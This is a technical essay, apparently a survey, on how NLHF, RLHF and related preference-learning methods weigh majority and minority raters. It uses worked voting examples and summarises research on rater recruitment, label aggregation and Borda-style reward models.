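For a 51–49 split, the exponent is 0.01/τ. The next table assumes that the reference model gives a and b equally often. The last column is for RLHF, where the Bradley–Terry score gap replaces P(a ≻ b) − 1/2. Figures are rounded.

| Raters who prefer a | NLHF, τ = 0.25 | NLHF, τ = 0.1 | NLHF, τ = 0.01 | NLHF, τ = 0.001 | RLHF, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
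| 51% | 51% | 52.5% | 73% | 99.995% | 51% |
| 80% | 77% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 99% | 88% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When a vote is close, NLHF favors the majority's response less strongly than RLHF does at the same τ, because the exponent for a 51–49 split is four times as large under RLHF.

RLHF with τ = 1 and an even reference model reproduces the raters' proportions at every split. No value of τ makes NLHF do this. At τ = 0.25, NLHF matches a 51–49 split but gives b 12% of the probability when only 1% of raters prefer it. It would give b nearly as much if no raters preferred it, because the preference probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far training can move the policy from the reference model. The extra probability comes from the reference model and depends little on the raters.

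The formula also limits what the penalty can do for a minority. If fewer than half of the raters prefer b, the exponential factor favours a, and b's share ends up below its share in the reference model, whatever the value of τ. A larger τ makes this loss smaller.

Suppose the reference model gives b only 1% of the time. If 49% of raters prefer b, its share stays below 1% at every τ. If 80% of raters prefer it, NLHF raises its share to 17% at τ = 0.1 and to nearly 100% at τ = 0.01. RLHF with τ = 1, which looked fair with an even reference model, raises it only to 4%. Depending on the reference model, a strong penalty can therefore keep a response rare even when a large majority prefers it. Weakening the penalty fixes this for majorities but doesn't help minorities.

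If the reference model gives b zero probability, the right-hand side of the formula is zero and b never appears, even if every rater would prefer it. Language models rarely give a text zero probability, but training has almost the same effect because it compares responses that the model itself has generated. A view that the reference model expresses once in a million answers will probably never come up for comparison.

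The penalty can keep the excluded bloc's response in the mixture, but how often the policy gives that response depends on the reference model. In the example with a₁, a₂, a₃ and b, the excluded bloc has 40% of the raters. Suppose the reference model gives b half of the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time. The policy then gives b 27% of the time at τ = 0.1 and about once in 22,000 answers at τ = 0.01. If the reference model instead gives b only 5% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the policy gives b 2% of the time at τ = 0.1.

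### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term preference collapse for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. They trace part of the problem to the penalty itself. With it, the policy that RLHF aims for is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ),

so even a reward model that represents the raters perfectly does not produce a policy that does. The reference model's own leanings remain in the result. If the reference model strongly favours one of two responses, the trained policy will too.

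To see how unevenly reference models assign probability, Xiao and colleagues used two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, to generate pairs of responses to the same prompts, then compared the probabilities each model gave to the two responses. One response was usually far more probable than the other. They suggest length may be the reason. A text's probability is a product with one factor for each token (a word or piece of a word), so longer texts tend to be much less probable.

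This is good evidence that the reference model assigns probability unevenly across individual texts, but weaker evidence that it does so across views. A model can express one opinion in thousands of long texts that are each improbable but together have a large share of the probability. Whether training erases an opinion depends on the total probability of the texts that express it, which these pairwise comparisons do not measure.

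As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching. The target is the policy

π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)),

which returns a 51–49 split as 51–49. To reach it, they replace the usual penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. They show that, among bonuses that depend only on a response's own probability, this is the only one that works, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. It amounts to using the ordinary penalty with τ = 1 and a reference model that gives every possible response equally often.

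A language model cannot sensibly start from there, since most strings of tokens are gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its text became unreadable, and its perplexity (a measure of how hard text is to predict) rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They then used the entropy bonus only for responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. This version produced normal text and brought the models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences on pairs of responses, by a measure they devised. But the reference model's probabilities now determine which responses get the bonus, so a view that the reference model almost never expresses is still at a disadvantage.

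Preference matching has a further weakness when there are more than two responses. Suppose the model can also give a paraphrase of response a that raters like equally well. The three responses then get probabilities in the ratio 51 : 51 : 49, so the two versions of a together get 67.5%, even though no rater has changed their mind. Matching also needs scores that fit the votes, and no such scores exist when preferences form a cycle.

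Matching the raters would be a poor goal for factual questions, because the model would repeat their mistakes as often as they make them. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for matching only when a prompt has no single correct answer.

### Can a different payoff help?

The payoff in the preference game is the preference probability P(y ≻ y′), but a designer could instead use some function of it, Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)). Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study such games without a penalty. They ask which functions keep the properties of the original game, and whether any would make the equilibrium match the raters' proportions.

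The winner-takes-all result is hard to avoid. The equilibrium always gives a Condorcet winner all the probability if and only if Ψ is at least as high for any majority as for a tie, and lower for any minority than for a tie. The size of these differences doesn't matter, so when a Condorcet winner exists, a payoff that barely distinguishes 51% from 99% leads to the same policy as one that exaggerates the difference.

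Shi and colleagues count this as a strength, because the policy will still be right even if the preference model misjudges the size of every majority, as long as the model identifies the correct winner in each pair. Identifying the winner is hard when the vote is 51–49, because an error of just over one percentage point reverses the result.

A payoff that is continuous at 1/2 keeps the policy inside the Smith set only if the payoffs for the two sides of a vote also always add up to twice the payoff for a tie. Some preference models in use break this rule because the two probabilities they give for a pair of responses, one for each order, do not add up to 1. A policy trained with such a model may give responses from outside the Smith set, which could include responses that an excluded group prefers, though only by accident.

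Payoffs that meet both conditions can differ in how they divide the probability within a cycle. In the example with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the ordinary payoff gives red, blue and green 60%, 10% and 30%. The log-odds payoff, log(P/(1 − P)), gives them 63%, 9% and 28%. A payoff that counts only which response won gives each colour a third. This last payoff jumps at 1/2, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that its mixture stays inside the Smith set. None of the three payoffs gives the groups probabilities in line with their size.

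Shi and colleagues suppose that an ideal policy π* gives every response the probability it deserves. They prove that no payoff makes π* the only equilibrium for every possible π* if the payoff meets three conditions. The payoff for answering y against a different response y′ must be a smooth function of the ratio π*(y)/π*(y′), which can be recovered from pairwise votes when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The payoff for two identical responses must be a constant, and neither payoff may depend on the number of possible responses.

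The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. If π* is the only equilibrium and gives every response some probability, it must score the same against every response the opponent might give.
2. This must remain true when a little of π*'s probability moves from one response to another. Writing x for the ratio, the payoff must then have the form A · log x + B + D/x.
3. Substituting this back into the first condition forces A to be zero, and D must balance a term that depends on the number of responses. Since the payoff may not depend on that number, D is also zero.
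4. Only a constant payoff is left. Under a constant payoff every policy is an equilibrium, so π* is not the only one.

Matching becomes possible if the payoff may depend on the number of possible responses, n. The payoff is then n − 1 when the two responses are the same and −π*(y′)/π*(y) when they differ. For a 51–49 split, the first player gets 1 for giving the same response as the opponent, −49/51 for answering a against b, and −51/49 for answering b against a. Answering a exactly 51% of the time guarantees an average of zero, and any other proportion can do worse. But the first player is now trying to guess the opponent's response rather than give the one raters prefer. For a language model, n is also enormous and unknown, because it counts every possible response.

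The theorem covers only games without a penalty, so it does not rule out using one to achieve matching. With the log-odds payoff, τ = 1 and a reference model that gives every response equally often, the equilibrium under the Bradley–Terry model is exactly Xiao and colleagues' target. But this setup brings back the problem of gibberish, and the game is then RLHF in another form. Designers who want a group's share of the probability to reflect its share of the raters therefore need something other than a new payoff, such as the proportional rules that voting theorists have developed.

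### More players and more cautious players

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that each policy competes with several opponents at once, such as earlier versions of the same model. This is meant to make training more stable and cover a wider range of preferences. Whether it affects a Condorcet winner depends on how the game scores a response against a group of opponents.

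The update rule that Wu and colleagues analyse averages the pairwise preference probabilities over the opponents. At a symmetric equilibrium all the opponents have the same policy, so averaging over ten of them gives the same number as facing one. The equilibrium condition is therefore the same as in the two-player game, and without a penalty the Condorcet winner still gets all the probability. Wu and colleagues also describe a score based on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. With this score, the response with the highest reward is the best choice whatever the opponents do, so the policy again settles on one response.

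A different group score would change the outcome. Suppose three players each give a response, which scores the share of raters who like it best of the three, with identical responses splitting their votes equally. In the 51–49 case, if all three players always answer a, each scores a third. A player who switches to b gets the votes of the raters who prefer b and scores 49%, so always answering a is not an equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player answers a 53% of the time and b 47%. The minority benefits because players who answer a have to split the majority's votes. With three players, this protection ends once the majority reaches two thirds. Wu and colleagues do not propose this score, but their framework allows it.

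Wu and colleagues also test a version in which the players face different sources of preferences. The argument about identical opponents does not apply to this version, and they offer no guarantee about the outcome of the training.

Horwitz and colleagues keep two players but make them averse to risk. They object that the ordinary game uses only averages, so it cannot distinguish a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that some raters love and others hate. Their players use a risk measure that penalizes responses whose results vary a lot, and the effect of this penalty depends on what varies.

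In the version that Horwitz and colleagues focus on, the risk comes from not knowing which response the opponent will give. If there is a Condorcet winner c and the opponent always answers c, nothing is uncertain and every other response scores below 1/2. Both players always answering c therefore remains an equilibrium, as it is without a risk penalty. The players cannot both settle on a mixture if there are no ties and the risk measure penalizes every result that varies. Answering c would score at least 1/2 against any such mixture, while at least one of the responses in it would score less than 1/2 once the player allows for risk.

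Their framework also allows for risk across groups of raters, which can change the result. Suppose the 51% and the 49% are two known groups, each unanimous, and the measure counts only the less satisfied group. Answering a against b then scores 0 because the second group never prefers a, and answering b against a scores 0 because the first group never prefers b. Without a penalty, always answering a, always answering b and choosing between them at random are all equilibria, so the larger group's two extra percentage points no longer decide the outcome. The game can account for the groups only if the developer has recorded which raters belong to each.

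## How the choice of raters and labels decides who is the majority

The outcome of the preference game depends on which groups did the rating, even when the game uses no information about groups, because P(a ≻ b) is an average over the people a developer sampled. Recruiting different people, weighting their votes or merging several votes into one label can each turn a minority of users into a majority in the training data.

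### Recruitment and weighting

Suppose a group makes up 45% of a model's users but 55% of its raters. If everyone in the group prefers b and everyone else prefers a, then 55% of users prefer a, but b wins 55–45 among raters, so the trained policy always answers b.

The groups need not be unanimous. Suppose instead that 60% of the group prefer b and 60% of everyone else prefer a. Support for b is then

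- among users, 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 49%;
- among raters, 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 51%.

Overrepresenting the group by ten points moves the vote by only two points, but that is enough to move all the probability from a to b.

A developer who knows the true shares can correct this by multiplying each vote from the group by 45/55 and every other vote by 55/45. Weighting adds noise, but here only as much as discarding about 4% of the votes would. If the group supplied 5% of the raters, each of its votes would need a weight of 9, and the weighted sample would be about as informative as an unweighted one a quarter of its size.

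Developers can weight raters only by traits they have recorded, and they must decide whether the raters should represent current users, the general public or the people whom the answers affect. The number of pairs each rater labels also matters. The preference probability gives every rater equal weight, but a model fitted to a collection of comparisons gives every comparison equal weight, so a rater who labels 500 pairs counts as much as 100 raters who label five each.

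When preferences form a cycle, changing the mix of raters can have stranger effects. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the preference probability as a weighted sum over rater types. With the three types in the colour cycle, there is no Condorcet winner if each type has less than half the weight. The next table shows how the maximal lottery changes with the weights.

| Raters ranking red, blue, green | Raters ranking blue, green, red | Raters ranking green, red, blue | Red | Blue | Green |
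|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 45% | 40% | 15% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 49% | 34% | 17% | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| 51% | 32% | 17% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Between the first row and the second, the developer has replaced some raters who put green first with raters who put blue first. This moves probability from green to red, which the blue-first raters rank last, without raising blue's probability. Between the last two rows, green's probability falls from 32% to zero, although the share of raters who put green first stays the same.

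### How differently groups rate

Recruitment matters only if groups rate differently. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Both estimates come from a regression that also accounts for age, country and politics.

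The differences carried over to models trained separately on each group's ratings with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Using women's ratings instead of men's lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.035, and using liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049. These effects, averaged over seven models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, are consistent but small.

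Raters also disagreed with others in their own group. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group for toxicity. Ali and colleagues found disagreement about 85.3% of the responses, but they counted a 4 and a 5 on their five-point scale as disagreement. Real groups therefore look more like the 60–40 example above than the unanimous one, and an unrepresentative pool of raters is most likely to change the result when the vote is close.

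It is harder to establish how often real raters' preferences form cycles. To find out whether three responses have a Condorcet winner, several people must compare the same three pairs. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to find out who gives feedback and how that affects people's welfare. It linked ratings from 1,500 participants, including census-representative samples from the UK and the US, to detailed profiles. But each conversation had only one participant, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out, so nobody can count majorities on individual responses. Few datasets keep several raters' separate votes on the same responses.

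In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) counted cycles using a learned judge, PairRM, instead of people. They found that 1.4% of the triples of model outputs they checked were cyclic. A set of eight responses contains 56 triples, so at this rate it would contain 0.8 cycles on average. Many of those cycles would not lead to mixing, because a cycle does so only if no response beats all the others. A single judge may also have more or fewer cycles than a population of raters, so the figure is weak evidence about how often NLHF would mix responses for human raters.

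### Hedging against the wrong mix of users

Reweighting requires a developer to know the true mix of users. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lottery for cases where the mix is uncertain. The paper compares whole models instead of responses to one prompt, so its lottery gives each model a probability of being used.

Their example has three models and two groups of users. Every contest within a group is an 80–20 victory:

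| Contest | English speakers prefer | Spanish speakers prefer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 against model 2** | Model 1 | Model 1 |
| **Model 2 against model 3** | Model 2 | Model 2 |
| **Model 1 against model 3** | Model 1 | Model 3 |

English speakers have a Condorcet winner, model 1, while Spanish speakers have a cycle. If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, model 1 wins both of its contests and gets all the probability. At 49%, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each and model 2 gets 1%. As the share of English speakers falls further, the probabilities keep changing even though each contest keeps the same winner. At 30%, model 2 gets 17%.

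A robust lottery has the best worst case over a set of plausible mixes. Write w for a mix of groups and M_w for the margins it produces. The robust lottery is the p that maximises

min over w, min over q of Σ p(a) · M_w(a, b) · q(b), summed over all pairs a, b.

The parameter ρ limits how far w may differ from the observed mix by letting at most a fraction ρ of the population move between groups. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ordinary maximal lottery, while ρ = 1 allows any mix, including one made up entirely of the worst-served group.

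In the two-language example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery gives model 1 two thirds of the probability, model 2 one third and model 3 none. Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1, and including model 2 helps because it beats model 3 in both groups. The lottery wins at least 40% of comparisons in each group against any opponent. Always using model 1 would win only 20% of comparisons against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

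The rule also gives some probability to the losing side of a close vote, provided that the sides are recorded groups. If two unanimous groups split 51% for a and 49% for b, response a gets all the probability until ρ reaches 0.01, the point at which a plausible shift could reverse the vote. Its share then falls smoothly, to 75% at ρ = 0.02 and 60% at ρ = 0.05. In a 60–40 vote, b gets nothing until ρ exceeds 0.1. At ρ = 1, each response gets half the probability whatever the group sizes, even in a 99–1 vote.

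The robust lottery does not help people who are outvoted within their own group. Khalaf and colleagues prove that if a model wins every contest in every group, the lottery always chooses it. A response that wins every contest 51–49 among both men and women would therefore receive all the probability.

A test of the method used data from LMArena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The data covered 23 models and 37,109 votes from April to July 2025, grouped by prompt language. About 71% of the votes were on English prompts, and the rest were on Polish, Russian and Chinese ones. The ordinary maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery at ρ = 1 sometimes chose DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick or Opus 4 instead.

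On votes held back for testing, raising ρ improved the win rate in the worst-served language and slightly lowered it in the best-served one. The overall win rate dropped by about 2% between training votes and test votes at ρ = 1, compared with 6% at ρ = 0. Raising ρ also improved the win rates of the worst-served groups on HUMAINE, a benchmark with votes grouped by ethnicity. HUMAINE's developers recruited 23,404 people across 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026).

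Khalaf and colleagues also prove a bound that gives a value for ρ if the votes are a random sample of future users. For four groups and 37,109 votes, this value is about 0.024 at 95% confidence. With that many votes, chance errors in the groups' shares are small, so a large ρ is useful mainly when the pool of voters is unrepresentative.

The evidence that particular pairs of models divide the language groups is weaker. For the five most divisive pairs, two randomly drawn groups had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. But those are the most extreme of 253 pairs, and each received few votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4, for example, received 54 votes on English prompts, 17 on Polish, 10 on Russian and five on Chinese. The groups also judged different prompts, so a reversal may mean that one model writes better Polish, not that Polish speakers have different tastes.

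Ahmed and colleagues build a similar safeguard into NLHF itself. They used a language model to write eight continuations for each of 8,000 film-review prompts and constructed three groups of artificial raters, who preferred detailed, brief or hedged text. Both standard NLHF and the robust version started from an equal mix of the groups. The researchers then drew 600 other mixes at random and checked which policy each preferred. At every setting in their main comparison, at least 77% of the mixes favoured the robust policy or were indifferent. That figure does not measure how strongly the mixes favoured it, and the researchers do not report a result for each group.

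In small games that Ahmed and colleagues built around one slim majority, policies that hedged against a large change in preferences did worse than standard NLHF when the actual change was small.

No study appears to have trained a model with NLHF on human ratings labelled by group and reported how well it served each group. Such reporting is possible with existing data. For example, *MixDPO* (2026) reports the results of two DPO variants on PRISM by demographic group, and finds that neither did worse than ordinary DPO for any group, measured by how clearly the model favours the responses people chose.

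### Several votes, one label

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments collect several votes on each pair, train only on the majority's choice, and discard the other votes as noise. Under RLHF, the reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the five-rater example, this would change the result from red to blue.

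If each label in NLHF records the majority preference of all raters, every preference probability for two different responses is 0 or 1. A Condorcet winner still gets all the probability because it wins every contest. In a cycle, the mixture now depends only on which response wins each contest, as in Kreweras's version of the rule. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024) calls such a mixture a C1 maximal lottery. In the cycle with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, each colour gets a third, as it did with the payoff that counts only which response won.

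Losing the vote margin matters more when training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives a and b equally often, a 51–49 vote gives a 52.5% of the probability. If the votes are reduced to a single majority label, a gets 99.3%, because a close vote and a unanimous one produce the same label.

In practice, a small panel of raters determines the majority. If three raters are drawn at random for each comparison and a fraction p of the population prefers a, the label favours a with probability 3p² − 2p³. A 51% majority then wins 51.5% of the labels, and an 80% majority wins 90%. This exaggerates majorities but never reverses them, so a Condorcet winner remains the Condorcet winner.

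Making every panel representative can be worse for a minority than drawing panels at random. Suppose two groups make up 60% and 40% of the population, and each votes as a bloc. If every panel has three members from the larger group and two from the smaller, it matches the population exactly, but the smaller group never wins a label. With random panels of five, the smaller group would win 32% of the labels.

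Panels with an even number of raters need a rule for ties. *Whose Gold?* examined MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each with votes from two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the tie-breaking rule would decide the experts' "majority" on about half the data. Suppose a developer with two raters per pair settles every tie in favour of the shorter response. A shorter response that only 30% of people prefer then wins 51% of the labels (1 − 0.7²), and NLHF treats it as the majority's choice.

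Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement in their own data. Keeping every rating reduced their models' toxicity score by 0.242, against 0.158 for majority labels and 0.039 for training only on responses that all raters scored alike. The amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Each response had about three raters, so keeping every rating gives a model more examples, but averaging the ratings leaves one label per response and still reduced toxicity by 0.229. The experiment used DPO on five-point ratings and measured toxicity, so it does not show that minority groups would get more of the responses they prefer under NLHF.

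### Simulated raters

Developers can also replace some raters with a language model that predicts how people would vote. If the model is wrong equally often about both sides, its mistakes shrink the margin but do not reverse it. The margin can reverse if the model is wrong about one side more often. Suppose 52% of people prefer b and the rest prefer a, and the model is wrong about one in ten of those who prefer b but none of those who prefer a. Support for b in the simulated vote is then 46.8%, so a has the majority.

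*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how to allocate a limited number of human votes when simulators misrepresent some people more than others. Its method estimates how much each human vote would improve the data, giving extra weight to people the simulator represents poorly and to any group the developer prioritises. The paper proves that considering only average accuracy can leave a group badly represented even when there are enough votes to meet every group's needs.

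Models trained only on simulated labels predicted people's preferences less well than models trained only on correct labels. When the method prioritised both a chosen group and poorly represented people, correct labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of that gap. The people in these training experiments were synthetic personas, so the size of the benefit for real groups is unknown.

The method can also miss errors that language models share. It estimates the simulator's errors from the predictions of other language models, because real votes are unavailable until the developer buys them. Suppose all of these models are 95% sure that someone prefers a, but the person actually prefers b. The estimated error, measured as the squared difference between prediction and vote, is 0.05, while the true error is 0.90. If language models share a misconception about a group, the method will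 estimate little benefit from buying votes from that group's members.

### From one prompt to many

A group of 40% of raters that disagrees with the other 60% on every prompt is a persistent minority and loses every vote. If there are instead three equal groups, and they take turns being outvoted by the other two, each vote splits 67–33 and each group wins on two thirds of the prompts.

Members of most real groups agree with each other less than this. Suppose members of the 60% and 40% groups each side with their own group on 70% of prompts. Every vote then splits 54–46 in favour of the larger group's response. Members of the larger group get the response they prefer 70% of the time, and members of the smaller group get theirs 30% of the time. Both percentages would stay the same if the larger group shrank from 60% to 51%.

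These examples assume that the policy can solve each prompt's game separately. The answer to a prompt then depends heavily on who rates the prompt, but not on how often it occurs. If Polish speakers rate the Polish prompts, they are the majority on those prompts however few they are overall.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes its responses to others. Halpern and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in reward models, where the shared parameters of a simple linear model can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. In the extreme case for a policy, the model must use the same style everywhere. Choosing that style is like choosing one agent for many tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats this choice as an election in which each task is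 a voter and the evaluator sets each task's weight.

Suppose that on 70% of prompts, 55% of raters prefer detailed answers, and on the other 30%, 90% prefer brief ones. A policy that could treat the two kinds of prompt separately would side with the majority on each. A policy that must use one style for all prompts would always give brief answers, because detailed ones win only 41.5% of comparisons overall. The 45% minority on the first kind of prompt would then get the brief answers it prefers. If the second kind made up only 10% of prompts, detailed answers would win 50.5% of comparisons and the policy would always give those. The mix of prompts can therefore decide the outcome, just as the mix of raters can. Real models fall between full separation and a single style, but neither extreme helps a group that loses 60–40 on every prompt, because the average is also 60–40.

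## How Borda-style reward models treat the same groups

The mix of raters and prompts affects both NLHF and RLHF, but RLHF also depends on which responses the raters compare. A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks responses by Borda score, which is the average chance that a rater prefers a response to one drawn at random from the pool of responses that raters see. Changing which responses are in that pool, or how often each appears, can change the winner even if raters' preferences stay the same.

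### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose a developer draws pairs of responses to one prompt independently from the pool, in which response z has share D(z). With unlimited votes, fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing the scores r that minimise

−Σ D(y) · D(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all ordered pairs y, z,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The derivative of this loss with respect to a single score, r(y), is

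D(y) · Σ D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)], summed over all responses z.

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so for every response y in the pool

Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z) = Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y, and the right side is the fitted model's prediction of that score. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward.

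This equation is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues recount that it appears in Ernst Zermelo's work and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, in both cases for votes that fit the model. Anderson and colleagues connected it with Borda's voting rule in 2009, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for RLHF.

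The result holds only if there are enough votes to estimate every preference probability and the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores. This doesn't change the ranking if all responses appear equally often. Otherwise, the penalty shrinks the scores of rare responses more towards zero, which can reverse a close ranking.

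The votes must also record how divided the raters are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 result that RLHF does choose a Condorcet winner if each pair of responses has only one label. A response that wins all its labels then has the highest possible Borda score. But only one rater decides each label, so the winner among the labels may not be the winner in the population.

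### Red, blue and the share of green

In Borda's original rule, each voter gives a response one point for every response they rank below it. In the five-rater example, blue gets two points from each of three raters and none from the other two, for a total of 6. Red gets one point from each of the three and two from each of the others, for a total of 7. Green gets 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use these totals to explain why RLHF settled on red in their colour experiments.

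If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward model makes these predictions:

| Contest | Raters who prefer the first colour | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Red against blue** | 40% | 58% |
| **Red against green** | 100% | 82% |
| **Blue against green** | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts each colour's average correctly but is wrong about every individual contest. Red's unanimous win over green raises its score above blue's, although most raters prefer blue to red. A policy that maximises the score always answers red, which is the minority's first choice and the majority's second.

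This outcome depends on how much green is in the pool. Let s be the share of raters in the majority and g the share of green. A few lines of algebra give

Borda score of red − Borda score of blue = g/2 − (s − 1/2).

Red therefore wins only if g is greater than the majority's margin, 2s − 1. With three raters against two, that margin is a fifth, so green must make up more than a fifth of the pool. Red wins if the pool is divided equally among red, blue and green, since green is then a third of it, but blue wins if there is no green. The split between red and blue in the rest of the pool doesn't affect the result.

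The same formula applies when the groups have the same two rankings but different sizes. If the majority is 51%, red wins when green exceeds 2% of the pool. If the majority is 90%, green would have to exceed 80% for red to win. Borda scoring can therefore easily reverse a bare majority, but it can reverse a large one only when the pool is unusual.

Developers often draw the comparison responses from the model they are training, and a better model produces fewer responses like green. Suppose a model starts by giving each colour a third of the time. One round of RLHF with τ = 0.1 makes it answer red about 95% of the time and blue about 5%, with almost no green. If the developer then collects new comparisons from this model and fits a new reward model only to those, blue scores higher than red. A second round with the same τ, starting from the trained model, gives blue 73% of the probability.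 The minority mostly loses the first choice it got in the first round, although no rater's ranking has changed. NLHF without a penalty would choose blue for any pool of responses, provided that raters compare each pair often enough for the preference model to learn which colour wins.

Green helps red only because two raters rank it between red and blue. If their ranking were red, blue, green, then blue would have 8 points and red 7. Borda scoring in effect treats the number of responses a rater ranks between two others as a sign of how strongly the rater prefers one to the other.

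Borda-style reward models give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. This is a known weakness of the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues extend the result to RLHF. Two raters whose true ranking is red, blue, green can make red win by claiming to prefer green to blue. Under the maximal lottery, blue would win whether or not they told the truth.

### Compromises, blocs and bland answers

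With only two responses, no third can be ranked between them, so Borda scores follow the majority in any pool of raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The reward model then scores information about the grant below other content, although low-income students may depend on it.

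A third response does not necessarily help either. Suppose 51 raters rank three political answers L, C, R and 49 rank them R, C, L. L gets 102 Borda points, C gets 100 and R gets 98, so the majority's favourite beats the compromise, as it does under the maximal lottery. This holds for any mix of the three answers.

The compromise C can win under Borda scoring only if the pool includes a weaker response that raters rank between C and the answer they oppose. With a vague answer V added, the rankings become L, C, V, R for 51 raters and R, C, V, L for the other 49. Everyone prefers C to V, but only 51% prefer L to V, so C has the highest Borda score if V makes up at least 2% of the pool. RLHF then chooses C, while the maximal lottery still always chooses L, which the 49 raters rank last.

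Halpern and colleagues report a classic criticism that Borda scoring favours bland responses over distinctive ones that people love or hate. The rankings would be the same whether C were a careful account of both sides or an evasion that nobody much likes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain more exactly what the score leaves out. A response's Borda score is the average, across raters, of the share of the pool that each rater likes less than that response, counting ties as half. A rater who already puts a response first cannot raise its score by liking it even more. The Pell Grant information loses for this reason. Ignoring extreme preferences also has an advantage, because a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

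They also tested the percentile account on artificial data in which each response was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's value to every rater was the number itself. From 0.8 up, its value was twice the number for half of the raters and zero for the other half, so the average across raters was still the number. At 0.8, where raters started to disagree, the Borda score fell from 0.90 to 0.45, even though the average value kept rising. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

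### Votes that mix two standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's group or the instructions the rater followed. They studied the effect of instructions with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters judged half of its comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful.

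The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both halves together. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with one harmful answer and one safe one.

| Votes used for training | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
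| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with the cautious method | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. The researchers ranked responses by a score near the bottom of that range (the first percentile), which penalises responses that are good by one standard and bad by the other. This roughly halved the rate at which the reward model preferred harmful answers and lowered agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points.

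These 2023 results showed that a single score can hide a conflict in the votes and that a range of scores can reveal it. They are only indirect evidence about minorities, because the conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

### Near-duplicate responses

Each new wording of an answer changes the comparison pool. With one blue, one red and one green response in the pool, red wins. Adding three paraphrases of red reduces green's share of the pool from a third to a sixth, which makes blue win. Adding paraphrases of green would instead increase red's lead.

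The same sensitivity appears with real votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took about 100,000 votes from LMArena and added ten simulated copies of one model, which raised some other models by as much as 15 places in a Bradley–Terry ranking.

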